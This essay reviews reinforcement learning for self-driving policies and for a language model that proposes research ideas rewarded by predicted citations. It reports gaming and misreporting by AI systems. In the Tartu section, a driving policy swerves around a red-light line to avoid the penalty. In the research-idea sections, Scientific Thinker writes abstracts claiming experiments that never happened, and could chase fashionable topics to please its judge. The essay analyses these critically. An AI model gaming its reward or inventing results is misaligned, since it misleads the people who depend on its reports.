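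A policy that learns to drive by trial and error has to train in simulation, because it crashes often at first and needs enormous experience. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained one policy on the equivalent of 57 years of driving and another on 630 years, each in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. The simulator can run this fast because it represents the world as a list of objects, positions and lanes instead of drawing realistic camera images for every step, which would be far slower. As a result, the largest experiments give policies exact positions, which a real car has to work out from its sensors.

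### Adding a reward to imitation

Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, tested a combination of the two methods early on. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, with the objective

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

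The first term is the return, in which $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The second term measures imitation and rises when the policy gives a higher probability to the action $a$ that the human took in situation $s$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Imitation guides the policy where recordings are plentiful, while the reward has the most influence in unusual situations.

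The reward had only two parts, both in metres:

$$R = \min(d - 1,\, 0) + \text{clip}(e - 1,\, -2,\, 0)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest object, $e$ is how far the car is inside the edge of the road, and "clip" keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car that passes 0.4 metres from another while well inside the road gets a reward of −0.6 at that step. The formula does not reward progress, comfort or obeying the law. Lu and colleagues left those to imitation, which let them avoid most of the difficulty of designing a reward.

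They tested the policy in ten-second scenes, sorted by how likely a collision or near miss seemed. On the hardest 1 per cent, the combined method failed in 38 per cent fewer scenes than imitation alone. It also failed less often than reinforcement learning alone, which swerved more and accelerated abruptly. The combined method also needed fewer examples. Imitation became notably worse when trained only on the hardest 1 per cent of scenes, but the combined method did not.

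The test counted collisions and leaving the road as failures, the same two events that the reward discouraged. All other road users repeated their recorded movements in both training and testing, so the experiment could not show whether the policy would have forced anyone to brake. It does show that a crude safety reward can correct a weakness in imitation. It provides little evidence on whether such a reward could produce good driving without human examples, though the swerving suggests that this one could not.

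### Driving among copies of itself

GigaFlow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, uses synthetic maps and no human driving data. It relies on self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself, as Go programs have done. According to *TerraZero* (2026), self-play automatically makes training harder, because the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. *SHRED* (2026) describes GigaFlow as a single policy that controls vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, all of which move according to the same physical model.

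Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu and adopted GigaFlow's approach to rewards. Their cars earn points for reaching waypoints, keeping near the lane centre, pointing along the road and moving. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration. Most of the reward weights vary at random from one car to the next, and the policy receives each car's weights as an input. One car may therefore face a large penalty for collisions while another faces almost none, so the policy has to learn to handle both. For testing, the researchers set the weights themselves.

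Sisask and colleagues report that GigaFlow scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes and, in long simulated drives, covered more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, meaning a collision or leaving the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in harder settings such as San Francisco. GigaFlow went about 4 times as far between incidents as human drivers by the first rate, and about 120 times as far by the second.

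The comparison with human drivers is weaker than it looks from the numbers. GigaFlow's long drives took place among copies of the policy, which had all learned to drive the same way, whereas human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, distracted or lost. The policy also had the exact position of everything, and it had been trained to avoid both of the events that were counted. The CARLA scores are more independent because the simulator controls the other traffic, but they too consist of route completion and penalties for events that a program can detect.

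Self-play also has a weakness in driving that it lacks in Go. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that works against strong copies tends to work against anyone. Road users mostly want to avoid each other, and many different conventions would let them do so. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow bridge. Copies of one policy might all learn that the faster car goes first, and never crash, but a human driver might expect the car closest to the bridge to go first. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that policies trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving, which reintroduces human data.

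### What went wrong in Tartu

On the three sets of CARLA routes, Sisask and colleagues' Transformer policy scored 29, 17 and 23, against GigaFlow's 93, 99 and 92. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GigaFlow did, and most of the gap came from breaking traffic rules and not finishing routes. Sisask and colleagues were not trying to match GigaFlow's scores, and they changed the map and the networks, but their better-known failures still show what has to be right in a reward and a simulator.

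The researchers watched 110 red-light violations. They attributed about 84 per cent to a difference in definitions, because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the intersection when the light changes, and their simulator did not. In the other 16 per cent, the policy was hacking the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalised cars for crossing it. The policy avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. This is an exploitable error in the sense used earlier, and a longer line would fix it. GigaFlow rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its red-light reward was very similar.

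The result was different at stop signs, where the researchers had deliberately left out any reward for stopping because they treated all stop lines as places to yield. In 62 per cent of the 117 violations, the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In another 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had largely learned to yield without a reward for yielding, presumably because cars that didn't yield had collisions.

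The researchers had to correct the simulator repeatedly. A policy can exploit errors in the simulated physics as well as in the reward, and in early experiments cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real tyre could hold, so the researchers added a limit on friction. The policies still made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random variation in how strongly a car responds to steering and acceleration.

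### A teacher that knows the whole scene

*DriveZero* (2026), a report by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, describes how to train a policy that drives from camera images alone. A teacher policy called DriveRL first learns by reinforcement with full knowledge of the scene, including exact positions. The camera policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's driving.

DriveRL trained on 922,703 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded traffic. The recordings supplied the starting positions and destinations, but the policy never copied the human driver. In half the simulated scenes, other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the other half, they followed a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and a few braked suddenly. Training took about 21 hours on 96 processors and covered roughly 330 years of simulated driving.

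The reward at each step was

$$r_t = h_t + (1 - d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right)$$

where $h_t$ is −1 for a collision or a larger penalty, based on −2, for leaving the road. Either event ends the drive and sets $d_t$ to 1. The term $g_t$ is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching the destination. The six scores $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, cover crossing lanes, keeping to the centre line, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, a car can't make up for tailgating with a smooth ride. A simulated drive has 110 steps, so perfect scores throughout add up to 1 point.

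The main measure was nuPlan's own score, which combines progress, safety, rule compliance and comfort. The table compares DriveRL with a replay of the human driver's recorded path on three sets of 15-second scenes.

| Test set | Human recording, replayed traffic | DriveRL, replayed traffic | Human recording, reacting traffic | DriveRL, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 95.16 | 80.32 | 94.25 |
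| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 89.97 | 68.80 | 89.18 |
| Test14-random | 94.03 | 94.50 | 75.86 | 95.00 |

DriveRL's large lead in reacting traffic doesn't show that it drives better than a person, because the human in this test is a recording, which can't brake when the simulated cars do something the real ones did not. The comparison is fairer with replayed traffic, where the lead shrinks to between 0.5 and 4 points. Even there, the test mostly scores DriveRL on what its reward measured.

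The camera policy trained on 100,000 scenes. It proposes 64 trajectories and picks the one with the highest predicted score. One part of the policy learned to imitate the teacher's trajectories, and another learned to predict the six components of PDMS, the score used in the NAVSIM benchmark. DriveZero-Scale, a version trained with additional simulated scenes, scored 95.3 on PDMS, against 94.8 for the human drivers.

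| Component of PDMS | Human driver | DriveRL | DriveZero-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Stays on the road | 100 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 99.1 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.8 | 95.3 |

Both policies beat the human drivers only on progress and did slightly worse on every safety component. The test exaggerates the safety deficit, because the other road users repeat the movements they made around the human's actual path, so the human could hardly collide with them. Some of the extra progress may also be a real improvement, since the Xiaomi team shows scenes in which the human hesitated on a clear road. But a policy that gets further in four seconds and collides slightly more often has not surpassed human drivers in the way most passengers would care about.

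Reinforcement learning also explains less of the camera policy's score than the policy's name suggests. In a smaller version of the experiment, the policy scored 93.92 when it imitated human trajectories and 93.61 when it imitated those of its teacher, DriveRL. It reached 94.41 only when the researchers also trained it on the teacher's trajectories from the same starting point to other destinations. This is an advantage of using a teacher, since a recording shows only where the human went, but it adds about half a point over imitating people.

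DriveZero-Scale completed an average of 54.5 per cent of the route on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in reconstructed street scenes not used in training. The other policies compared completed less, but this result is hard to reconcile with driving better than a human.

Traffic lights give the clearest example of how a higher benchmark score can accompany worse driving. Neither the reward for the main DriveRL policy nor the nuPlan score takes red lights into account. When the team added a penalty for running them in a separate experiment, violations in scenes where the human had complied fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points.

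### Training in reconstructed streets

Camera policies can also train in closed loop if the simulator can render what the car's cameras would see. Newer simulators reconstruct a street in three dimensions from a real car's recordings and render it from wherever the simulated car goes. RAD and AlpaGym apply reinforcement learning to camera policies in such scenes. According to *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this requires large amounts of simulated driving, and rendering each step takes a lot of computation.

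*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that cost by using a teacher like Xiaomi's. The teacher learns from exact positions. It is rewarded for progress along the route while in its lane, with a small bonus for reaching waypoints, and penalised for collisions and leaving the road. The camera policy then drives in AlpaSim, a simulator of reconstructed streets. In each situation the policy gets into, the teacher shows how it would continue, and the policy learns from that. The policy therefore also learns to recover from its own mistakes, whereas DriveZero's camera policy learns only from recorded situations.

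In an experiment with simpler policies, this method matched direct reinforcement learning with about a thousandth of the simulated driving. The researchers then applied it to two existing camera policies, TransFuser and VaVAM, and tested them in AlpaSim. AlpaSim gives a drive zero for an at-fault collision, leaving the road or straying too far from the route, and otherwise scores its progress. The test therefore again resembles the teacher's reward. TransFuser's score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 per cent. VaVAM's rose from 3.9 to 37.1 per cent, although simple imitation of human drivers in the same kind of scene had already raised it to 25.2.

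TransFuser's at-fault collisions also rose, from 10.2 to 23.4 per cent of scenes. A car that soon leaves the road has fewer chances to hit anything, which may explain part of the increase, but the higher score does not reflect the extra collisions. Alpamayo 1.5, a much larger model from the chip company NVIDIA, scored 55.2 per cent on the same scenes and had at-fault collisions in 4.8 per cent of them. It averaged 0.92 kilometres between infractions, compared with GigaFlow's 3 million. The scenes and the definition of an infraction differ, but the gap is large enough to show that GigaFlow's figure is a poor guide to the performance of a car that depends on cameras. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that earlier self-play results in driving all used exact positions as input.

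Alpamayo's developers do use reinforcement learning. *Lao Siji* reports that an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, was trained on trajectory scores. Yang and colleagues report that Alpamayo-R1's reward also penalises explanations that don't match what the car does. The comparison with the smaller policies can't show how much of Alpamayo 1.5's lead came from such rewards, because the models also differ in size and data.

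A policy can do well in AlpaSim without reinforcement learning. *Lao Siji* started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system already in use on the road. The researchers let it drive in reconstructed scenes and corrected its steering with a program that had access to the map. The resulting policy came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge. The researchers also ran several other policies in AlpaSim and compared the results with those policies' NAVSIM scores.

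| Policy | PDMS on NAVSIM | Score in AlpaSim (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 |
| TransFuser, trained further in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.774 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.377 |

The two policies that had practised in AlpaSim did far better there than those that had not, regardless of their NAVSIM scores. AutoVLA, whose developers had used trajectory scores as a reward, came last. The comparison favours *Lao Siji*, since its developers used these test scenes to choose their settings. Still, the pattern suggests that policies benefited from practising in situations their own actions had created, and that corrections can work as well as rewards. DriveZero and OPTED are missing from the table because neither had working code and trained models available when the researchers submitted their paper.

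### Evidence from real roads

A simulator can only test a policy against the physics and road users that its makers built in. Trials on real roads would be the natural check, but Yang and colleagues describe them as scarce, because they require vehicles, safety drivers and permits. They mention HDP, which reports tests on real roads, and DriveAnchor and RAD-2, which report trials on real vehicles. The results can't be compared because the vehicles, sensors, routes and measures all differ. For Alpamayo-R1 they cite a response time of 99 milliseconds, which shows that a model can run fast enough for a car but doesn't measure how well it drives.

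The Xiaomi team put DriveRL on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city road. The *DriveZero* report includes a video of this but does not give the distance driven, number of takeovers or collision rate. The policy on the road was the teacher, not the camera-only policy with the record NAVSIM score. The teacher received the positions of other road users from the car's separate detection and mapping software.

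Some of this research comes from companies whose technology is on the road. Most of the researchers who wrote *Imitation Is Not Enough* worked at Waymo, and NVIDIA researchers contributed to *OPTED*. These experiments were done in simulation, so they can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the software in any company's cars. Da Col and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated practical reinforcement learning for camera-based policies on the scale that superhuman driving would require.

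### Does a rough reward suffice?

These results support the optimistic view that a good enough simulator makes a precise reward unnecessary in judgement-heavy domains. On this view, poor judgement eventually causes something that a program can detect. Policies have learned to merge, overtake and give way from a handful of crude reward terms, although nobody has written down what good driving is. The best example is the cars in Tartu that stopped for others without a reward for doing so.

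DriveRL's reward shows how crude the terms can be. Consider the check for risk that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier driving rewards. A car that stays still in the middle of its lane could collect nearly all of the 1 point for the six quality scores. A perfect drive to the destination earns 1.5, and a crash halfway earns about 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, driving pays better than staying still if

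$$1.5\,p - 0.5\,(1 - p) > 1$$

which means that $p$, the chance of a perfect drive, has to exceed 75 per cent. The reward would therefore accept a crash in almost one drive in four. The trained policy came nowhere near that rate, and lost only about 1 to 3 points out of 100 on nuPlan's collision measure. It could reach its destination without crashing, and earned more when it did. The size of a penalty matters much less when a policy can satisfy all the terms at once than when it has to give up one for another.

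At a red light, the policy does have to choose between stopping and making progress. Without a penalty for running the light, the reward gives it no reason to stop, and the simulated traffic gives it little reason if cars seldom cross at that moment. The same applies to any consideration that neither the reward nor the simulated road users enforce, such as not frightening a cyclist or not making the driver behind brake hard. A sceptic can therefore argue that reinforcement learning has succeeded only on the checkable part of driving, and that the tests can't show how it handles the rest because they check the same part.

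Both views fit the scores, but they differ on what would happen among real road users. The evidence supports the optimistic view only for aspects of judgement whose absence leads to an event the simulator detects, and only to the extent that simulated road users behave like real ones. Giving way at a junction meets both conditions reasonably well. When the other cars are recordings, courtesy fails both because the simulator doesn't detect discourtesy and the recorded cars don't react to it.

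The Xiaomi team tried training DriveRL among copies of itself, a method called self-play, and the average nuPlan score barely moved, from 93.01 to 93.11. The team still used self-play for the cars on real roads, because replayed and rule-following traffic does not respond to a car as real drivers do. The nuPlan score could not reflect this difference because the benchmark's background cars follow the same kind of rule.

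## Training a model to judge and propose research ideas from citation counts

Research ideas have no immediate, automatic test of quality. Someone has to spend months carrying an idea out, and specialists may still disagree about what the result is worth. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citation counts as a judgement that researchers already provide in the course of their work. Their method, reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), trains a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations. Its predictions then serve as the reward for Scientific Thinker, a policy that proposes new ideas.

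The evidence that training worked is much weaker for Scientific Thinker than for Scientific Judge. Scientific Judge's judgements can be checked against real citation counts, but Scientific Thinker's ideas have none because nobody has published them.

### Turning judgement into prediction

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and papers in some fields collect more than those in others. Tong and colleagues therefore took 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024 and paired those from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 per cent of the larger count, so a paper with 100 citations could be paired with one that had 60 but not with one that had 80. This left 696,758 pairs.

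The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them, and names the one it expects to have more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO compares eight answers to each question. This is ordinary RLVR, with citation counts used to check the answers. The model can't change those counts, so it can't earn a reward through persuasive writing, as it might with an LLM judge. But citation counts measure how much attention a paper received rather than its quality.

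The main test used 728 pairs with clearer differences, of at least 32 citations and 50 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.3 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 72.7 | Not trained |
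| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.7 | Not trained |

Larger models did better, and each doubling of the training data added roughly the same number of points. Llama ended nearly 20 points below the Qwen model of similar size.

The lead over general models may not last. In a summer 2026 revision of the paper, training on 720,341 pairs raised Qwen3-30B from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent without training on the task.

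### Better judgement or more consistent answers?

To guard against a preference for whichever paper comes first, Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random scores 25 per cent instead of 50, and one that always picks the first paper scores 0. The smallest Qwen model initially scored 7.0 per cent, probably because on most pairs it picked a different paper in each order or failed to give a usable answer, so the low score doesn't show that it preferred the less cited papers.

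Part of each gain may therefore come from consistency. Let $c$ be the share of pairs that a model gets right in both orders and $i$ the share on which its choice depends on the order. If it saw each pair only once, in a random order, its accuracy would be

$$c + \frac{i}{2}$$

because it would be right on half of the pairs where order decides the answer. For the untrained Qwen3-30B, $c$ is 66.3 per cent. The remaining 33.7 per cent includes both contradictions and steady mistakes, and the score doesn't separate them. If they were all contradictions, the model's accuracy on a single showing would have been about 83 per cent, slightly above the trained model's 80.6. If they were all steady mistakes, it would have been 66.3. The 14.3-point gain could therefore reflect much better judgement or hardly any.

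Other rows of the table show that consistency can't explain all of the improvement. If each pair of ideas had been shown only once, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B could have scored at most 72.6 per cent, while the trained version would have scored at least 76.9. At least 4.3 points of its gain must therefore come from better prediction, and at least 2.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Consistency is also useful in itself, since a reward that depends on the order in which two ideas are shown is partly random.

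### Later papers, other fields and peer review

A model might have learned from its original training data which papers became famous. In one example that Tong and colleagues reproduce, Scientific Judge's explanation for its choice includes the statement that the software library Open3D "has been cited over 10,000 times". To rule out memory, they tested the models on papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs. On 514 pairs, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 71.6 to 78.2 per cent after training.

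Some parts of that test were very small. Mathematics had only nine pairs, so the reported rise from 44.4 to 55.6 per cent means that the model got five pairs right instead of four. The revised version has 904 pairs, 104 of them in mathematics. It also gives separate results for 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after the release of both Qwen3 models. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on these pairs rose from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent, which is good evidence that training improved its predictions and not just its recall. But these papers had little time to collect citations, so this part of the test measures early attention.

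The results for other fields are weaker. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B only on computer science papers, its average score over all fields rose from 66.3 to 70.5 per cent, compared with 80.6 when it trained on every field. Its score in mathematics fell from 70.5 to 63.9. Much of what the model learns about citations therefore seems specific to a field.

On 160 pairs of biology papers from another preprint server, the first version reported that training on arXiv papers raised the model's score from 45.0 to 71.2 per cent. The revised version reports a rise from 65.0 to 70.6 per cent. The gain shrank from 26.2 points to 5.6, almost entirely because the untrained model's score was higher. A test this small is a poor basis for claims about transfer to biology.

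Predictions of peer review look stronger, but the test used only the highest- and lowest-rated papers from each year. Tong and colleagues had Qwen3-30B predict which of two submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, was more likely to be accepted, and its accuracy rose from 76.8 to 87.7 per cent. The median difference in ratings within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, whereas reviewers and funders mostly need help with papers rated between these extremes.

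### Rewarding ideas by win rate

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Its ideas have no answer key, so Scientific Judge supplies the reward by comparing them with each other. For a group of $G$ ideas about the same paper, the reward for idea $o_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

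where $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if Scientific Judge predicts more citations for $o_i$ than for $o_j$, and 0 otherwise. Pairwise judges of open-ended writing reward responses in the same way. A group of eight ideas needs 28 comparisons.

Every comparison has exactly one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, whether its eight ideas are poor or excellent. The training reward therefore can't show whether the policy is improving. Measuring improvement requires comparing the group's ideas with ideas from outside it.

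Tong and colleagues trained two policies on 4,000 papers from January to July 2025, starting from Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Both used the 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge. For each of 200 other papers from the same months, the trained and untrained policies each proposed an idea, and GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea would receive more citations. The larger trained policy won 81.5 per cent of the time and the smaller one 76.5 per cent. On 200 papers from later in the year, the larger won 83.0 per cent and the smaller 76.0 per cent.

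The researchers also trained the larger policy with an untrained Qwen3-4B as the judge. That policy won 73.0 per cent of contests on the first set of papers and 70.5 per cent on the later set.

### What the win rate measures

Two equally good policies would each win half the time, so 81.5 per cent is a gain of 31.5 points. The untrained judge accounted for 23 of those points, and training it on nearly 700,000 citation pairs added the other 8.5. With only 200 test papers, chance could shift that 8.5-point difference by about 8 points in either direction. The 12.5-point difference on the later papers is less likely to be due to chance, although each figure comes from a single trained policy.

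The three evaluators come from different companies than the reward model, so a policy that had learned only to exploit quirks of Scientific Judge would probably not have scored well with all of them. But the evaluators received the same instructions as the reward model, to decide which of two papers would have more citations. A bias that language models share, such as favoring broad claims, could therefore raise both the reward and the test score.

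Tong and colleagues defend the panel by reporting that its majority vote picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4 per cent of the time. This figure isn't comparable with Scientific Judge's 80.6, because the panel was shown each pair in a random order, while Scientific Judge had to choose correctly in both orders. The panel's figure also comes from abstracts of finished research, which report findings that a proposal doesn't yet have.

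Scientific Thinker nevertheless reports successful experiments that never took place. Its instructions ask for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and the untrained policy responds to them in the same way. One seed paper argues that RLVR narrows the range of a model's answers. In response, the trained policy proposed a reward for unusual reasoning and wrote that the method "reduces answer-level entropy" while it "expands the diversity of correct solutions". Lower entropy normally means less varied answers, so the two claims are hard to reconcile. Gemini 3 Pro called this idea "better-branded", and all three evaluators preferred it to the untrained policy's.

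Tong and colleagues also compared the larger policy's ideas with the three evaluators' own. The policy's average win rate rose from 30.3 per cent before training to 54.2 per cent after. They conclude that it "proposes research ideas with higher potential impact", but they measured only whether language models predicted more citations for its ideas after reading a title and abstract. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas by experiment and suggest carrying out some of them.

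### Ideas that researchers carried out

An earlier experiment shows why that test matters. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 experienced researchers in natural language processing. Each received an idea at random, without knowing whether a person or a language model had proposed it, and had three months to carry it out. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

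People proposed 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the other 24. Reviewers in a previous study had scored the same ideas as written proposals, on the same scale from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | Model ideas, as proposals | Model ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
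| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four after execution. Their scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. Si and colleagues call this loss the ideation-execution gap.

The experiment doesn't establish that the human ideas were better in the end. When the reviewers' scores are averaged for each idea, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant. When each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on every measure in the table except novelty, but reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence. The evidence is firmer that the model's ideas lost their advantage once they were carried out.

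Proposal scores were also a poor guide to individual projects. Their correlations with the scores after execution were mostly weak, and for the model's ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. If experts can't tell from a proposal how a project will turn out, a panel of language models probably can't do so reliably.

The system that generated the model's ideas also filtered them in a way that resembles Scientific Thinker's training. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 seed ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Choosing tournament winners favours ideas that look good to the ranker, and training on win rates does so much more strongly. Si and colleagues didn't test whether the ranking contributed to the gap.

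Their results may not carry over to current models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old. The study also covers only one field. Participants could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the method in each idea, whereas a researcher working on their own idea might have revised or abandoned it after the first bad result.

Having people carry out each idea and using the results as the reward would be impractical. Scientific Thinker's training involved 4,000 papers with eight ideas each, or 32,000 ideas. At 103 hours per idea, carrying them all out would take about 3.3 million hours, or 1,650 years of full-time work. The training rounds would also have to run one after another, so 30 rounds of three months each would take seven and a half years.

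Testing a finished policy is much cheaper. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project before computing costs. At that rate, carrying out 20 ideas from Scientific Thinker and 20 from the untrained policy would cost a little over $100,000. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists two other possibilities that Si and colleagues leave open. A reward model could learn to predict the results of experiments instead of readers' opinions, and a system could use the results of completed projects to improve its next ideas.

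### A narrower range of ideas

A policy's ideas can each look reasonable but be too similar to one another. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this problem by comparing collections of ideas. They took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences, used a language model to extract each paper's central idea, and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then proposed ideas from the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers.

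GPT-5.4-mini labelled every idea with one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method. In a check on 150 papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers. Connecting separate lines of research was the motivation for 12.1 per cent of the human ideas and for 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the ideas from each of the nine models. The method mainly combined or unified existing approaches in 5.1 per cent of the human ideas and in 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of each model's ideas. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human pattern of motivations, but more than a third of its ideas would need a different motivation to match it.

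Someone who read the ideas one at a time might not notice this. The same annotator rated how precisely each idea identified the obstacle it was meant to overcome, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas averaged 2.60 and the human ideas averaged 2.56.

The design of the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The models were given a few related papers and told to find gaps across them, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human authors had no such instruction, and Chen and colleagues chose the earlier papers with hindsight. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the models' ideas were not filtered. Still, all nine models differed from the human authors in the same direction and by a wide margin.

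Scientific Thinker's reward has no term for variety. It compares ideas about one paper at a time, so if Scientific Judge tends to pick proposals that connect two popular topics, the policy gets more reward by making that kind of proposal for every paper. Chen and colleagues tested general models, so their results can't show whether training on citations makes the narrowing worse. Tong and colleagues list recognising distinctive and diverse ideas as future work.

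### Citations as a reward

Citations are a doubtful measure of an idea's value, even if predicted perfectly, because they also reflect popularity. Pairing papers by subfield removes some of this effect, but a subfield such as machine learning contains both crowded and neglected topics, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are coarse. In one of their examples, Scientific Judge correctly predicted that a report on scaling up reinforcement learning for language models would be cited more than a paper with machine-checked proofs. Its reasoning described the first topic as "trending" and the second as "niche". In another example, it also chose correctly, and its reasons included the "brand power" of Google's Gemini models.

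Both forecasts were right about citations, so the reward is misspecified if the designer wants ideas that advance knowledge. A policy can't add Google's name to its ideas, but it can choose a fashionable topic. Given a seed paper on financial reasoning, Scientific Thinker proposed a system that adapts to live market data. GLM-5 preferred the idea partly for its "alignment with current research trends".

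Citations also take time to accumulate. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the sum of the citations it can expect in every future year, but their labels can only count citations received by the time they collect the data. Suppose one paper receives 40 citations in its first year and none afterwards, while another receives 5 a year for 20 years. After two years the counts are 40 and 10, so the first paper is the preferred one in the training pair. The second paper catches up after eight years and has 100 citations after 20. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers start slowly, and for some theories the wait has lasted decades. Training only on old papers would give more reliable labels, but the judge would learn what researchers valued a generation ago.

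The judge also learned from abstracts that people wrote to describe work they had done. When they claimed a large improvement, they usually had an experiment to support it, and other researchers cited the paper because they could use the result. Scientific Thinker can make the same claim without doing the work. If the judge predicts more citations for bolder claims, Scientific Thinker could exploit that error by inventing results. Gao and colleagues found that a learned reward becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data, and an abstract with invented results may differ from the judge's training data in a way the judge can't detect.

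In mathematics, researchers can check a trained policy against the true answers the same day. With a policy that proposes research ideas, they would have to wait for people to carry out the ideas, publish them and collect citations. Only then could they train a new judge on the kinds of proposal the old one had misjudged. Wide use of such a policy could also distort the citation counts. If thousands of researchers took its suggestions, papers on the topics it proposed most often would multiply and cite one another. Citation counts would then appear to confirm the judge's predictions, whether or not the ideas had been worth pursuing.

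## Choosing between scientific theories when the verdict takes decades

Citation counts show within a few years whether other researchers noticed a paper, but it can take much longer to find out whether a theory is right, and in the meantime the evidence may favour a rival. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI might do especially badly in science. Many people expect the opposite, because experiments can check a theory much as tests check a program. Patel's essay grew out of an interview with Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, released in April 2026 as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*.

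Patel argues that tests of a theory can take decades or centuries, that experiments seldom rule out every alternative, and that a better theory may at first predict no more accurately than the one it replaces. Scientists nevertheless settle on good theories sooner than these obstacles would suggest. Patel thinks they rely on judgement that nobody understands well enough to put into words, let alone turn into a reward.

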